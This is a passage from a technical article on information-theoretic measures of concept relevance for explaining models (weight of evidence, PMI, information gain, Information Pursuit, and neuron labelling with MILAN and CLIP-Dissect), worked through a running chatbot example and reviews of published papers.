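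The formula can also compare the advice with one chosen alternative rather than with all other replies. Suppose 1,000 of the replies without the advice suggest asking a pharmacist, and 700 of those followed a document that mentions a medicine. The weight of evidence for "see a doctor" over "ask a pharmacist" is then log₂(0.5/0.7), or −0.49 bits. The mention of a medicine is mild evidence against the advice in this comparison, even though it is evidence for the advice over all other replies combined. A score for "relevance to the advice" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher names the alternative.

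### Adding up evidence, and counting it twice

Weights of evidence for several concepts can be added if the concepts are conditionally independent, meaning independent of each other both among inputs with the outcome and among inputs without it. The invented concept "mentions a symptom" applies to 600 of the documents with the advice and 2,700 of the others, and is conditionally independent of mentioning a medicine. A second invented concept, "mentions a dose", applies to 400 of the documents with the advice and 900 of the others. It fails the condition because all of these documents also mention a medicine.

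| Second concept | Its weight alone (bits) | Sum with medicine (bits) | Rate of advice the sum predicts | Actual rate with both concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| symptom | 1.00 | 2.58 | 40% | 300 of 750, or 40% |
| dose | 2.00 | 3.58 | 57% | 400 of 1,300, or 31% |

The sum for doses is wrong because a document that mentions a dose is already known to mention a medicine. Weighing the second concept only among documents that have the first corrects this. Among medicine documents, a dose appears in 400 of the 500 with the advice and 900 of the 1,500 without it, so it adds log₂(0.8/0.6) = 0.42 bits, for a correct total of 2.00. In the opposite order, the dose contributes 2.00 bits and the medicine contributes nothing. The total is the same, but each concept's share depends on which one comes first. The formula does not determine the order, which is a serious problem for a claim that one particular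 concept is the relevant one.

PMI is not generally additive, even under conditional independence. For example, medicines and symptoms have PMIs of 1.32 and 0.86 bits, which sum to 2.18, but their joint PMI is 2.00. Adding larger PMIs can imply a probability above 100%. For A and B, it multiplies the 10% base rate by 2.5 and by 8, which gives 200%. Adding their weights of evidence instead gives odds of 12 to 1, or 92%, which is possible but still too high if every antidote counts as a medicine, because the true rate is then 80%.

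Additivity is central to Good's argument for the measure. He proved that the weight of evidence is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that depends only on P(c|Y) and P(c|not Y), determines the posterior probability once the prior is known, and adds up over separate pieces of evidence.

Naive Bayes classifiers assume conditional independence, so each feature contributes exactly its weight of evidence to the log-odds. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) compares this with the Shapley value, a feature's share of the prediction under a method from game theory. There, the Shapley value is the weight of evidence minus its average over the population. The absence of a medicine has a weight of −0.74 bits and applies to 80% of documents, so the average is −0.27 bits. The Shapley value of a medicine is then 1.86 bits, and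 that of its absence is −0.46 bits. Both methods double-count doses and medicines in the same way.

### Three scores for one prediction

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko set three measures side by side in 2008. They wanted to explain a classifier's prediction for a single input, so they compared p, the probability of a class given all the features, with q, its probability without one feature. How to obtain q from a model that expects every feature is a question about the baseline. Given p and q, the measures are:

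- the probability difference, p − q
- the information difference, log₂ p − log₂ q
- the weight of evidence, log₂ p/(1 − p) − log₂ q/(1 − q)

If the reader knows only that a document mentions a medicine, p is 0.25 and q is the base rate, 0.1. The information difference then equals the PMI, which is 1.32 bits. The probability difference is 0.15 and the weight of evidence is 1.58 bits.

Within one prediction, p is the same for every feature, so all three measures put the features in the same order, from the strongest support to the strongest opposition. Across predictions, they can disagree completely:

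| Change in probability | Probability difference | Information difference (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 8% | 0.07 | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 3.17 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.46 |

A different row ranks first under each measure. The last row shows why the information difference can mislead when an outcome is already likely. The information difference is 0.14 bits for the outcome but −3.32 bits for its absence, although both describe the same change. The weight of evidence is 3.46 bits for the outcome and −3.46 for its absence. Good objected to the probability difference on similar grounds, because it is the same for a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 as for one from 3/4 to 1, although only the second ends in certainty. A user would still need the probability difference to work out how many more replies will contain the advice.

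### Rival measures of confirmation

Philosophers of science have long debated the same formulas as measures of how strongly an observation confirms a hypothesis. The measures agree on whether an observation supports a hypothesis, but not on how much. Fitelson pointed out in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (1999) that many arguments about degrees of confirmation depend on an unstated choice of measure.

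The raven paradox illustrates how an argument can depend on the choice of confirmation measure. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to confirm that all ravens are black. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, usually reply that a black raven confirms it much more. Easwaran (2011) notes in *Bayesianism II* that several versions of this reply depend strongly on the measure. Broessel (2013) shows in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* that no single measure makes all the important arguments of this kind valid. Easwaran also reports David Christensen's more tolerant conclusion that it is useful to have several measures because they capture different comparisons.

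B is more relevant to the advice than A by all three measures, but how much more depends on the measure. B scores 4.7 times as high as A on the difference, 2.3 times as high on PMI and 3.3 times as high on the weight of evidence. A statement such as "twice as relevant" therefore needs a named measure and a reason for choosing it.

### Ranking explanations in Bayesian networks

The choice of measure can also decide which explanation a system returns. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, and Yuan and colleagues use such networks to find the best explanation x for an observation e. They compare two scores:

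belief update ratio = P(x|e) / P(x) = P(e|x) / P(e)

generalised Bayes factor = P(e|x) / P(e|not x)

The first is the probability ratio, and the logarithm of the second is a weight of evidence. The explanation is now the hypothesis and the observation is the evidence, so to apply these scores to the chatbot, one has to ask how strongly the advice points to each concept:

| Explanation | Belief update ratio | Generalised Bayes factor |
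|---|---|---|
| A (medicine) | 2.5 | 4.00 |
| A, and the document has an even number of words | 2.5 | 3.00 |
| B (antidote) | 8 | 8.06 |
| C (snake venom) | 10 | 10.01 |

In this direction, A's weight of evidence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits instead of 1.58 because, unlike PMI, the measure is not symmetric. C's score is finite because the chatbot also gave the advice after documents without snake venom.

The second row assumes that half of the medicine documents have an even number of words, with or without the advice. This irrelevant detail leaves the belief update ratio unchanged but lowers the generalised Bayes factor. Yuan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever someone adds an irrelevant detail to an explanation that the observation has made more likely. They also prove that if two explanations have the same ratio above 1, the one with the higher prior probability has the higher factor.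 The factor therefore favours short explanations without a separate penalty for length.

One example is an electric circuit in which current flows although it should not. One faulty gate could explain the current, as could either of two pairs of faulty gates. The best pair has a factor of 42.62, the single gate 39.44 and the other pair 35.88. Adding to the best pair that the single gate works lowers the factor to 42.15. Choosing the explanation that makes the current most likely would instead select the one in which all four gates are faulty. Choosing the most probable statement about one gate would select "this gate works", which has a probability of 0.699 but explains nothing. If the best pair is already known to be faulty, the factor for the single gate drops from 39.44 to 1.03, so it adds almost nothing to the explanation, much as the medicine added nothing once the dose was known.

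### Explanations for people

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) built a full explanation method on the weight of evidence in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. They took from philosophy and the social sciences the idea that people explain, in small steps, why one thing happened instead of another. Their method therefore rules out classes in stages. It might first explain why a patient's illness is viral instead of bacterial, and then why it is flu instead of another virus. At each stage, the user sees the prior log-odds and the weight of evidence of each feature or group of features. If the classes have no natural groups, the method splits the remaining classes roughly in half at each stage.

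The tutorial for users called evidence "not worth mentioning" if it multiplies the odds by less than 3, "substantial" up to 10, "strong" up to 100 and "decisive" beyond that. On this scale, medicines multiply the odds by exactly 3, the boundary between "not worth mentioning" and "substantial", and antidotes, which multiply the odds by 36, are strong evidence.

The method needs the probability of the features given each class, which most classifiers don't compute. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate it by fitting a second model to the classifier's predictions. In their test, the estimates improved with more samples and got worse with more features. But both the classifier and the second model were naive Bayes, so the test couldn't reveal errors from wrongly assuming independence.

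They then interviewed ten machine learning practitioners as they used the tool. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants answered questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories from 59 features. Seven of the ten struggled with prior class probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them. They still correctly answered questions for which the priors were relevant, perhaps because the tool also displayed the class probabilities. Seven accurately explained how the model had ruled out other categories. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value.

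Displaying the base rate separately was one of the method's main aims, and users found that part hardest. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether users would have done better or worse with another method.

### Testing other explanations

In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (September 2026), Conti, Daka and colleagues apply the weight of evidence to explanations from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each input feature an importance score. Both can involve random sampling, so their scores may vary between runs. The hypothesis is that a certain set of features is the relevant one, and the evidence is how often repeated runs select exactly that set.

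For a hypothesis that names k features, Conti and colleagues set the prior probability at 1/2ᵏ. With two features, this is 1/4, or odds of 1 to 3. If 40 of 50 runs select those two features, the posterior odds are 4 to 1. The odds have grown by a factor of 12, so the weight of evidence is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits.

They first took a hypothesis from history, that sex and ticket class decided who survived the *Titanic*, and tested it on 50 passengers:

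| Method | Infinite support | Finite support | Infinite opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 27 | 23 | 0 |
| SHAP | 23 | 0 | 27 |

SHAP gave the same result on every run, so each passenger's score was either positive or negative infinity. Conti and colleagues interpret the negative cases as passengers for whom another feature, such as age, mattered. The hypothesis describes the passengers as a whole, so an explanation of one prediction can differ from it without being wrong.

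A second test used data with three informative features and seven noisy mixtures of them. With little noise, LIME's choices matched the features the model relied on much better than they matched the three informative features, because the model was using the mixtures. The two match scores converged once noise made up 70% or more of the mixtures. Between 50% and 70% noise, LIME matched the informative features better than it matched the model it was supposed to explain. At 65%, narrowing the region that LIME samples around each input brought the two scores together, which suggests that the default region was too wide.

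With no outside reference, Conti and colleagues used each method's own average over its runs as the hypothesis, so that the score measures stability. The table shows how many of 50 inputs received an infinite positive score on each of four datasets:

| Method | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phone prices | Customer churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| SHAP | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |

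They also prove that this score tends to infinity as the variation between runs shrinks to zero. A method that gives the same wrong answer every time would therefore receive the highest possible score for stability. Like C's infinities, these come from treating a frequency of 50 out of 50 as proof that the probability is 1.

Finite scores are also hard to interpret, because the prior and the posterior measure different things. The prior is the probability that the named features are relevant, whether or not others are too, but a run counts as support only if it selects exactly the named features. With ten features, a method that picked three at random would match a given set of three in 1 of 120 runs on average, while the prior is 1/8. Random choice would therefore score about −4.1 bits instead of 0. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an exact match may be too strict and that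 other priors are possible. A prior equal to the probability of an exact match by chance would give random choice a score of 0.

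## Information gain and mutual information

PMI and the weight of evidence describe what happens when a concept is present. Information gain also takes account of the documents that lack it. It is the average fall in uncertainty about the outcome from learning whether a document has the concept:

information gain = H(Y) − H(Y|c)

H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome, which is 0.469 bits for the advice to see a doctor. H(Y|c) is the average entropy that remains once it is known whether the concept is present. The chatbot gave the advice after 25% of the documents that mention a medicine, an entropy of 0.811 bits, and after 6.25% of the others, an entropy of 0.337 bits. A fifth of the documents mention a medicine, so the average is 0.2 × 0.811 + 0.8 × 0.337 = 0.432 bits. Information gain is the difference between H(Y) and H(Y|c), which for medicines (A) is 0.469 − 0.432 = 0.037 bits. The same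 calculation gives about 0.002 bits for antidotes (B) and 0.0003 bits for snake venom (C).

This is the reverse of the order by PMI, and the gap is wide: A's information gain is nearly 20 times B's.

The two measures are closely related, because information gain is PMI averaged over all four cells of the table. Let y stand for either advice or no advice, and let c stand for the concept being either present or absent. H(Y) is the average of −log₂ P(y) over the four cells, and H(Y|c) is the average of −log₂ P(y|c). Subtracting the second from the first gives

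information gain = Σ P(c,y) log₂ ( P(y|c) / P(y) )

where the sum runs over the four cells and each logarithm is the PMI of one cell.

| Cell | A: share of documents | A: PMI | A: share × PMI | B: share of documents | B: PMI | B: share × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept, advice | 5% | 1.32 | 0.0661 | 0.08% | 3.00 | 0.0024 |
| concept, no advice | 15% | −0.26 | −0.0395 | 0.02% | −2.17 | −0.0004 |
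| no concept, advice | 5% | −0.68 | −0.0339 | 9.92% | −0.01 | −0.0010 |
| neither | 75% | 0.06 | 0.0442 | 89.98% | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.037 | 100% | | 0.002 |

Swapping the concept and the outcome doesn't change the information gain, which is why it is also called mutual information. Learning whether the chatbot gave the advice removes the same 0.037 bits of uncertainty about whether the document mentions a medicine.

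### Strong when present, or useful on average

PMI suits someone who already has a document about an antidote, while information gain suits someone who can ask one question about a document picked at random. "Does it mention an antidote?" is a poor question to ask about a random document, because the answer is "no" for 9,990 of the 10,000 documents, and a "no" only lowers the probability of the advice from 10% to 9.93%.

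Rarity also limits information gain, because a concept can't remove more uncertainty about the outcome than there is about the concept itself. The entropy of a concept found in one document in 1,000 is only 0.011 bits. Even if all ten antidote documents had led to the advice, B's information gain would be 0.0033 bits, an eleventh of A's. Ranking concepts by information gain can therefore place a perfect but rare trigger far below a weak, common cue.

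Information gain is never negative, and "mentions a medicine" has the same score as "does not mention a medicine". A concept that suppresses the advice can therefore score as high as one that prompts it, so the score needs to be reported with PMI or a plain difference in rates to show the direction.

Information gain also depends on the base rate of the outcome. In the balanced dataset, where half of the documents led to the advice, A's information gain rises to 0.093 bits, although its PMI falls. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains that a medical test's mutual information with a disease likewise depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The channel capacity, which is the highest value that any base rate could produce, does not depend on the actual base rate, but it also does not describe a particular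 population.

### The information in a single answer

A person reading an explanation has one document and one answer, not an average over both answers. Two definitions of the information in a single answer are in use. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or surprise, which measures how far the answer has moved the probabilities:

surprise = Σ P(y|answer) log₂ ( P(y|answer) / P(y) )

For a document that mentions an antidote, this is 0.8 × 3.00 + 0.2 × (−2.17) = 1.97 bits. The second definition is the reduction in entropy, H(Y) − H(Y|answer), which is 0.469 − 0.722 = −0.25 bits for the same document.

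| Answer | Probability of the advice | Surprise (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| medicine: yes | 25% | 0.13 | −0.34 |
| medicine: no | 6.25% | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| antidote: yes | 80% | 1.97 | −0.25 |
| antidote: no | 9.93% | 0.000004 | 0.002 |

Both definitions average to the same information gain when each answer is weighted by how often it occurs, but for single answers they can differ in sign. For example, the reader could be 90% sure before opening the document that the chatbot would not give the advice, and only 80% sure that it will after finding an antidote in the document. The prediction has reversed and is much better for this document, but it is less certain than before.

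The same can happen when a medical test result raises the probability of a disease from 0.5% to 50%. The surprise is 2.83 bits, while the entropy rises from 0.045 bits to 1 bit. In one of Benish's examples, a result redistributes the same set of probabilities among four diseases. The entropy stays at 1.75 bits, but the surprise is 0.625 bits because a different disease is now the most likely.

Each definition has a property that the other lacks. Surprise is never negative, and Bonmati, Bardera and colleagues (2018) note in *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory* that it is the only way of dividing mutual information among single answers that guarantees this. Deweese and Meister (1999), studying how much a single response of a nerve cell conveys, proved in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol* that entropy reduction is the only definition that adds up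 over successive observations. They considered the lack of this property a serious flaw in the usual measure.

In another of Benish's cases, a screening test raises a patient's probability of cancer from 5% to 30%, and a better test then lowers it to 1%. The surprises of the two results are 0.467 and 0.446 bits, which add up to far more than the 0.036 bits for going straight from 5% to 1%. The entropy reductions are −0.595 and 0.800 bits, which add up to the correct total of 0.206. Benish makes the surprises additive by weighting both steps by the final probabilities. The screening test then scores −0.410 bits because it moved this patient's probability in the wrong direction, even though the test worked properly.

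Readers can't tell from the name "information gain" which definition an author has used. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* uses it for the entropy reduction from one clinical finding, while *Ranking the Impact of Different Tests on a Hypothesis* uses it for the surprise. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) defines "pointwise information gain" as entropy reduction and warns that it can be negative. The two definitions agree when all the possibilities start out equally likely, as in the primary-care example, so a textbook case may not reveal the difference.

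Surprise is usually the better measure for a claim about relevance. Under entropy reduction, finding an antidote would count as less informative than finding no medicine, even though finding an antidote raises the probability of the advice eightfold. Entropy reduction is more useful for deciding whether to stop asking questions, because that decision depends on how much doubt remains.

### Information Pursuit

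Information gain can also build an explanation one question at a time. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced the procedure, now known as Information Pursuit, in 1996 for tracking roads in satellite images. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, turned it into a general method for predictions that people can follow. The user first writes a set of questions about the input, such as "does the bird have a yellow belly?". The method then works as follows:

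1. Compute the information gain of every question about the class, and ask the question with the highest.
2. Keep only the possibilities that fit the answer, and recompute the information gain of every remaining question.
3. Ask the best question again, and repeat.
4. Stop when no remaining question would add more than a small amount, or when one class is probable enough.

The prediction is the most probable class given the answers, and the list of questions and answers is the explanation. The first question is the same for every input, but later ones depend on earlier answers.

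In the running example, suppose the possible questions are whether the document mentions a medicine, a dose or an antidote. The dose question has the highest information gain, at 0.038 bits, followed by the medicine question at 0.037. If the document mentions a dose, it must also mention a medicine, so the medicine question adds no further information. If it does not mention a dose, the medicine question adds only 0.004 bits. Unlike the weight of evidence, Information Pursuit thus avoids counting the same evidence twice and puts the questions in order. But the explanation begins with doses because of a difference of only 0.001 bits, and a slightly different sample of documents could have put medicines first.

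The method explains its own predictions, not those of another network. Each prediction depends only on the answers, so the explanation is complete from the answers onward. The answers themselves may still come from a network that nobody can interpret. In the bird experiment, for example, a neural network answered the questions from the picture.

#### Estimating the gain after many answers

Estimating information gain by counting matching examples soon fails. After 20 yes-or-no answers there are about a million possible combinations, and few or no examples in the dataset will match the one at hand. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate plausible sets of answers for each class from a hidden list of numbers. They assume that the answers are independent given the class and the hidden numbers. At each step, a sampling algorithm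 finds hidden numbers that fit the answers so far. The network then predicts the answers to the remaining questions, and the method computes each question's information gain from those predictions.

The method needed 5.2 questions on average to reach 99% confidence on handwritten digits, where each question reveals a 3×3 patch of pixels. It needed 14.7 of 312 possible questions to identify a bird species, and 199.3 of 1,000 to find the topic of a news item.

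| Task | Accuracy of Information Pursuit | Accuracy with all questions answered | Accuracy of the best unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| bird species | 76.7% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| news topics | 71.2% | 71.7% | 86.5% |

For birds and news, stopping early lowered accuracy very little. Restricting the model to questions that a person can understand lowered it much more, especially for news, where the questions cover which words occur but not their order. But for digits, stopping early lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, and the restriction lowered it by less than one.

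Every concept in the news task is rare. Each question asks whether a certain word appears, and an item contains fewer than nine of the 1,000 words on average, so nearly every answer is "no". One travel item took 125 questions. The probabilities began to concentrate only when the method reached "eat", which the item contained, followed by the stems of "city", "visit", "York" and "bar". A person could have picked out those five words at a glance, but Information Pursuit has to choose each question before the answer is available, so it favours the question that is best on average over the one that matters most for this item.

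Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared Information Pursuit's chains with the patches that two attribution methods, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, rated most important. With equal numbers of patches, those from Information Pursuit predicted the digit correctly 96.8% of the time, against 88.0% for the better attribution method. On pictures of clothes, DeepSHAP's patches were more accurate, at 88.4% against 85.6% for Information Pursuit. The researchers scored all the patches with a generative model of the kind that Information Pursuit relies on, which may have favoured that method.

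#### Learning to choose the next question

The generative version is slow because it must estimate an information gain for every question at every step. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoid these estimates by training two networks together. The querier picks the next question based on the answers so far, and the classifier predicts the class from those answers plus the new one. Training adjusts both networks to bring the classifier's prediction close to the true class.

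The best possible querier under this training selects the same questions as Information Pursuit. With an ideal classifier, the average error after a question depends on how much uncertainty about the class remains, and the question with the highest information gain leaves the least. The proof applies to ideal functions, which trained networks only approximate.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues first trained the querier on randomly chosen sets of answers, then on the sets its own choices produced, to prepare it for different situations. On handwritten digits, each question took 0.11 seconds instead of 47. They compared accuracy using the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of questions, where 1 is perfect. The generative version was slightly ahead on digits (0.964 to 0.956), birds and news, and the variational version was ahead on Japanese characters (0.911 to 0.872) and clothes.

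The gains were larger in medical diagnosis. After 20 questions about symptoms, the variational version identified the right one of 200 diseases in 68% of simulated patients, compared with 56% for a generative method. On two small datasets of about 500 training cases each, the generative method was slightly better, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues had expected. The variational querier is faster, but it selects a question without producing an information gain in bits, so a user can't see how much more informative that question was than the second-best one.

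#### Questions from a language model

*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that question a user. The probabilities these models give to possible answers are often overconfident or underconfident. In the paper's tests, entropy computed from these probabilities stayed almost flat as the answers came in, so it was a poor guide for choosing the next question.

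Their method measures uncertainty by the size of a prediction set instead. It uses cases with known answers to find a probability cut-off such that the set of all options above it contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. When a model's predictions are uncertain, the set must be large to reach that rate, whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate. The method chooses the question expected to leave the smallest set, because the entropy can't exceed a bound that grows with the logarithm of the expected set size. But the question with the smallest bound may not have the smallest entropy, so the method only approximates Information Pursuit.

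Chan and colleagues use one cut-off for each number of questions asked, because a separate cut-off for every possible history of questions and answers would need far too many cases. The 90% therefore holds on average over histories, not for each one.

They tested the method on 20 Questions, where one language model had to identify one of 20 animals by questioning another model. Both were copies of the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They compared the method with Uncertainty of Thoughts, which looks several questions ahead.

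| Method | Answers allowed | Average number of questions | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | yes or no | 13.6 | 57% |
| Information Pursuit | yes or no | 11.4 | 31% |
| Conformal Information Pursuit | yes or no | 11.9 | 37% |
| Information Pursuit | free text | 10.0 | 65% |
| Conformal Information Pursuit | free text | 10.6 | 83% |

Allowing free-text answers helped more than changing the measure of uncertainty. With yes-or-no answers, looking ahead worked best. The conformal version of Information Pursuit also beat the ordinary version on medical exam questions in internal medicine and paediatrics, where one model had to get the facts about a patient from another. In neurology the two versions performed about equally well, perhaps because only 36 cases were available to set the cut-offs.

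### When the answers may be wrong

All of these methods treat each answer as correct. But a detector that looks for a concept in a medical image will answer yes or no even if the relevant part of the body is not visible. In *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2026) estimate the uncertainty of each answer by running the detector many times with random parts of it switched off and measuring how much the results vary.

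The variational method has two new versions. The explicit version, EUAV-IP, hides doubtful answers from the classifier. The implicit version, IUAV-IP, gives the uncertainties to the querier as input, and the querier learns to favour reliable questions because its training penalises wrong answers. On average over five medical datasets, the implicit version was about 5% more accurate than the original variational method and used 20% fewer questions. In one ultrasound image of a malignant breast tumour, the original method relied on two doubtful answers, both wrong, and classified the tumour as benign, while both new versions classified it correctly.

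A follow-up from the same group tempers this result. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, checked whether the concepts in each explanation were correct, not only the diagnosis. Their averages cover five datasets, four of which are also in the earlier paper:

| Method | Explanations without a wrong concept | Correct diagnoses | Concepts per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
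| variational | 50.0% | 82.8% | 7.2 |
| implicit uncertainty | 57.8% | 84.6% | 6.0 |
| explicit uncertainty | 64.0% | 84.2% | 5.5 |
| generative | 65.4% | 83.8% | 4.7 |
| ReCAP | 84.7% | 85.8% | 2.0 |

Both uncertainty-aware versions improved on the variational method, but neither was as reliable as the older generative one, which ignores uncertainty. Even with the generative method, 27% of the correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong concept. In this table, shorter explanations are more often free of errors, partly because each extra concept is another chance to be wrong. But length isn't the only factor. On blood cell images, ReCAP stayed above 90% when the number of concepts was fixed at any value from two to ten, while the other methods generally became less reliable as the number grew.

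ReCAP replaces information gain with a criterion based on pairs of cases with different diagnoses. It selects the question expected to separate the most pairs, weighted by probability. One reason is that information gain can miss concepts that matter only together. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a patient has one of two findings but not both, and each finding independently occurs in half of all patients. Either finding alone has an information gain of zero, although the two together determine the diagnosis. Because Information Pursuit evaluates only the next question, it may never select either finding.

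A simulation with eight concepts tested this. Two were informative only in combination, three were rare but decisive, and three were weak cues. Information gain favoured the rare, decisive concepts and reached 70% to 81% accuracy with two to seven questions. ReCAP asked about the pair first and reached 80% after two questions and at least 81% from the third onwards, close to the 84% possible with all eight. With a single question, information gain was more accurate, at 62% compared with 51%. It also did better than ReCAP when the pair's joint effect was weak or absent. The simulation also qualifies the point about rarity, since a rare concept disappears from a ranking by information gain only if more common concepts are informative by themselves. Here they were not, so the rare ones came first.

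### Scoring neurons by mutual information

Mutual information can also match neurons to concepts. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) scores each pair of a neuron and a concept on saliency and selectivity. Saliency is the mutual information between the neuron's activations and the concept's labels, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. Selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of the neuron's saliencies for all concepts in the set.

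There are several ways to normalise mutual information, and the definition of saliency does not specify one. The choice can reverse a ranking, as the running example shows:

| Information gain divided by | A (medicine) | B (antidote) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (bits) | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| the larger of the two entropies | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| the smaller of the two entropies | 0.079 | 0.173 |

The last row ranks B first because it divides the gain by B's own entropy, which is very small. A saliency of 0.17 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula for the divisor.

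Selectivity depends on which concepts are in the set. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.2 for one concept and 0.05 for each of four others, its selectivity for the first is 0.5. Adding ten more concepts with a saliency of 0.02 each lowers this to 0.33, although the neuron has not changed.

To rule out chance, Knauer and colleagues shuffle the concept labels among the samples many times and count how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. This is sensible because mutual information estimated from a limited sample tends to be too high. They keep each sample's labels together when shuffling, to preserve the relations between concepts, and correct for the large number of pairs tested.

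Knauer and colleagues applied the scores to TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, using records from a hospital emergency department. The network predicted death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, or admission to hospital. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, such as diseases of the circulatory system at the top level and heart failure below it. Many codes applied to only one or a few cases, so they dropped every code that applied to fewer than 100. A filter like this would remove antidotes and snake venom from the running example before scoring.

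Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for specific concepts. The neuron-concept pairs with the best combined saliency and selectivity involved cancers, obesity, heart failure and depressive episodes, among others, and came from early, middle and late layers. One neuron in the first layer responded to a group of fluid and salt disorders, and its saliency was 0.12 lower for the closely related concept of fluid loss. Top-level codes had higher selectivity than detailed ones, but Knauer and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation, since there were only 24 top-level codes and several hundred at each of the other levels.

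Knauer and colleagues also tried sparse probes, classifiers that predict a concept from a few neurons, but these missed the most selective neuron-concept pairs. They conclude that finding such pairs requires checking every combination of neuron and concept. The scores show an association between a neuron and a diagnosis, but they did not change any neuron's activation to see whether the predictions depended on it.

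## Naming what a neuron responds to

Knauer and colleagues could test each neuron against a ready-made list of diagnostic codes. Most networks come without such a list, so a researcher has to examine the inputs that most activate a neuron and describe what they have in common. Choosing the label with the highest P(label|examples), the probability of the label given those inputs, favours vague labels. "Animal" fits any set of pictures that "dog" fits, and some descriptions are common whatever the picture. PMI corrects for this by subtracting log P(label) from log P(label|examples), where P(label) is the label's probability without reference to those inputs.

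Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, measured the problem in captioning programs. They took the five most frequent captions in a training set, such as "a large long train on a steel track", and paired them with images that lacked at least one of the objects named. For 73% of the images, a captioning model gave one of these wrong captions a higher probability than at least one human-written caption for the image. A standard quality score had the same bias. A program that could name only ten common objects, such as "man", "tree" and "wall", scored 0.11, while a modern captioning system scored 0.10. Using mutual information to choose among candidate captions made the chosen captions more specific.

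### MILAN

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, applied PMI to neurons in a method called MILAN. MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask marking the active region. To compute PMI, it estimates P(label|examples) with a captioning model and P(label) with a small language model that never receives an image. Both models were trained on 60,000 descriptions that crowd workers wrote for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models.

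Plain PMI produced clumsy text, because subtracting log P(label) also penalises ordinary words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore used weighted PMI (WPMI), which Wang and colleagues' work had suggested:

WPMI = log P(label|examples) − λ log P(label)

This measure equals the plain likelihood when λ = 0 and PMI when λ = 1. MILAN uses λ = 0.2 and chooses among 50 candidates that already have a high likelihood. On four networks left out of the training data, its labels were closer to human descriptions than labels chosen by likelihood alone. But the gain varied from 0.01 to 0.08, on a similarity score of about 0.3.

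Because λ is so small, some labels are still vague. One neuron that people described as responding to sea life was labeled "similar color patterns". But the labels were good enough to guide changes to a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images that often had the class name written in a corner, then tested it on images with random class names. Deleting 13 neurons whose labels mentioned text raised its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8% to 63.7%.

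### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need to train new models. They used CLIP, a pair of existing networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and a text that describes it. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a set of probing images and a list of possible labels, usually the 20,000 most common English words. Build the concept matrix, which has a row for each image and a column for each label. Each entry is the inner product of the two lists of numbers, and is high if the label suits the image.
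2. Record the neuron's average activation on each image.
3. Compare the neuron's activations with every column of the matrix, and choose the label with the highest similarity.

One of the similarity functions they tried is WPMI. It needs probabilities, so a softmax function first converts each row of the matrix into positive numbers that sum to 1. If M(x,t) is the entry for image x and label t, then p(t|x) is exp(a·M(x,t)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels, with a = 2. The score for label t and neuron k is

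WPMI = Σ log p(t|x) − λ log p(t)

where the sum runs over the 28 images that most activate neuron k, and λ = 0.6. To estimate p(t), the method multiplies p(t|x) over the top images of each neuron in the layer, and then averages these products over the neurons.

The right number of top images may differ between neurons, so Oikarinen and Weng also devised SoftWPMI. It gives each image a probability w(x) of belonging to the neuron's examples. This probability falls steadily from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The first term of the score becomes

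Σ log( 1 + w(x)(p(t|x) − 1) )

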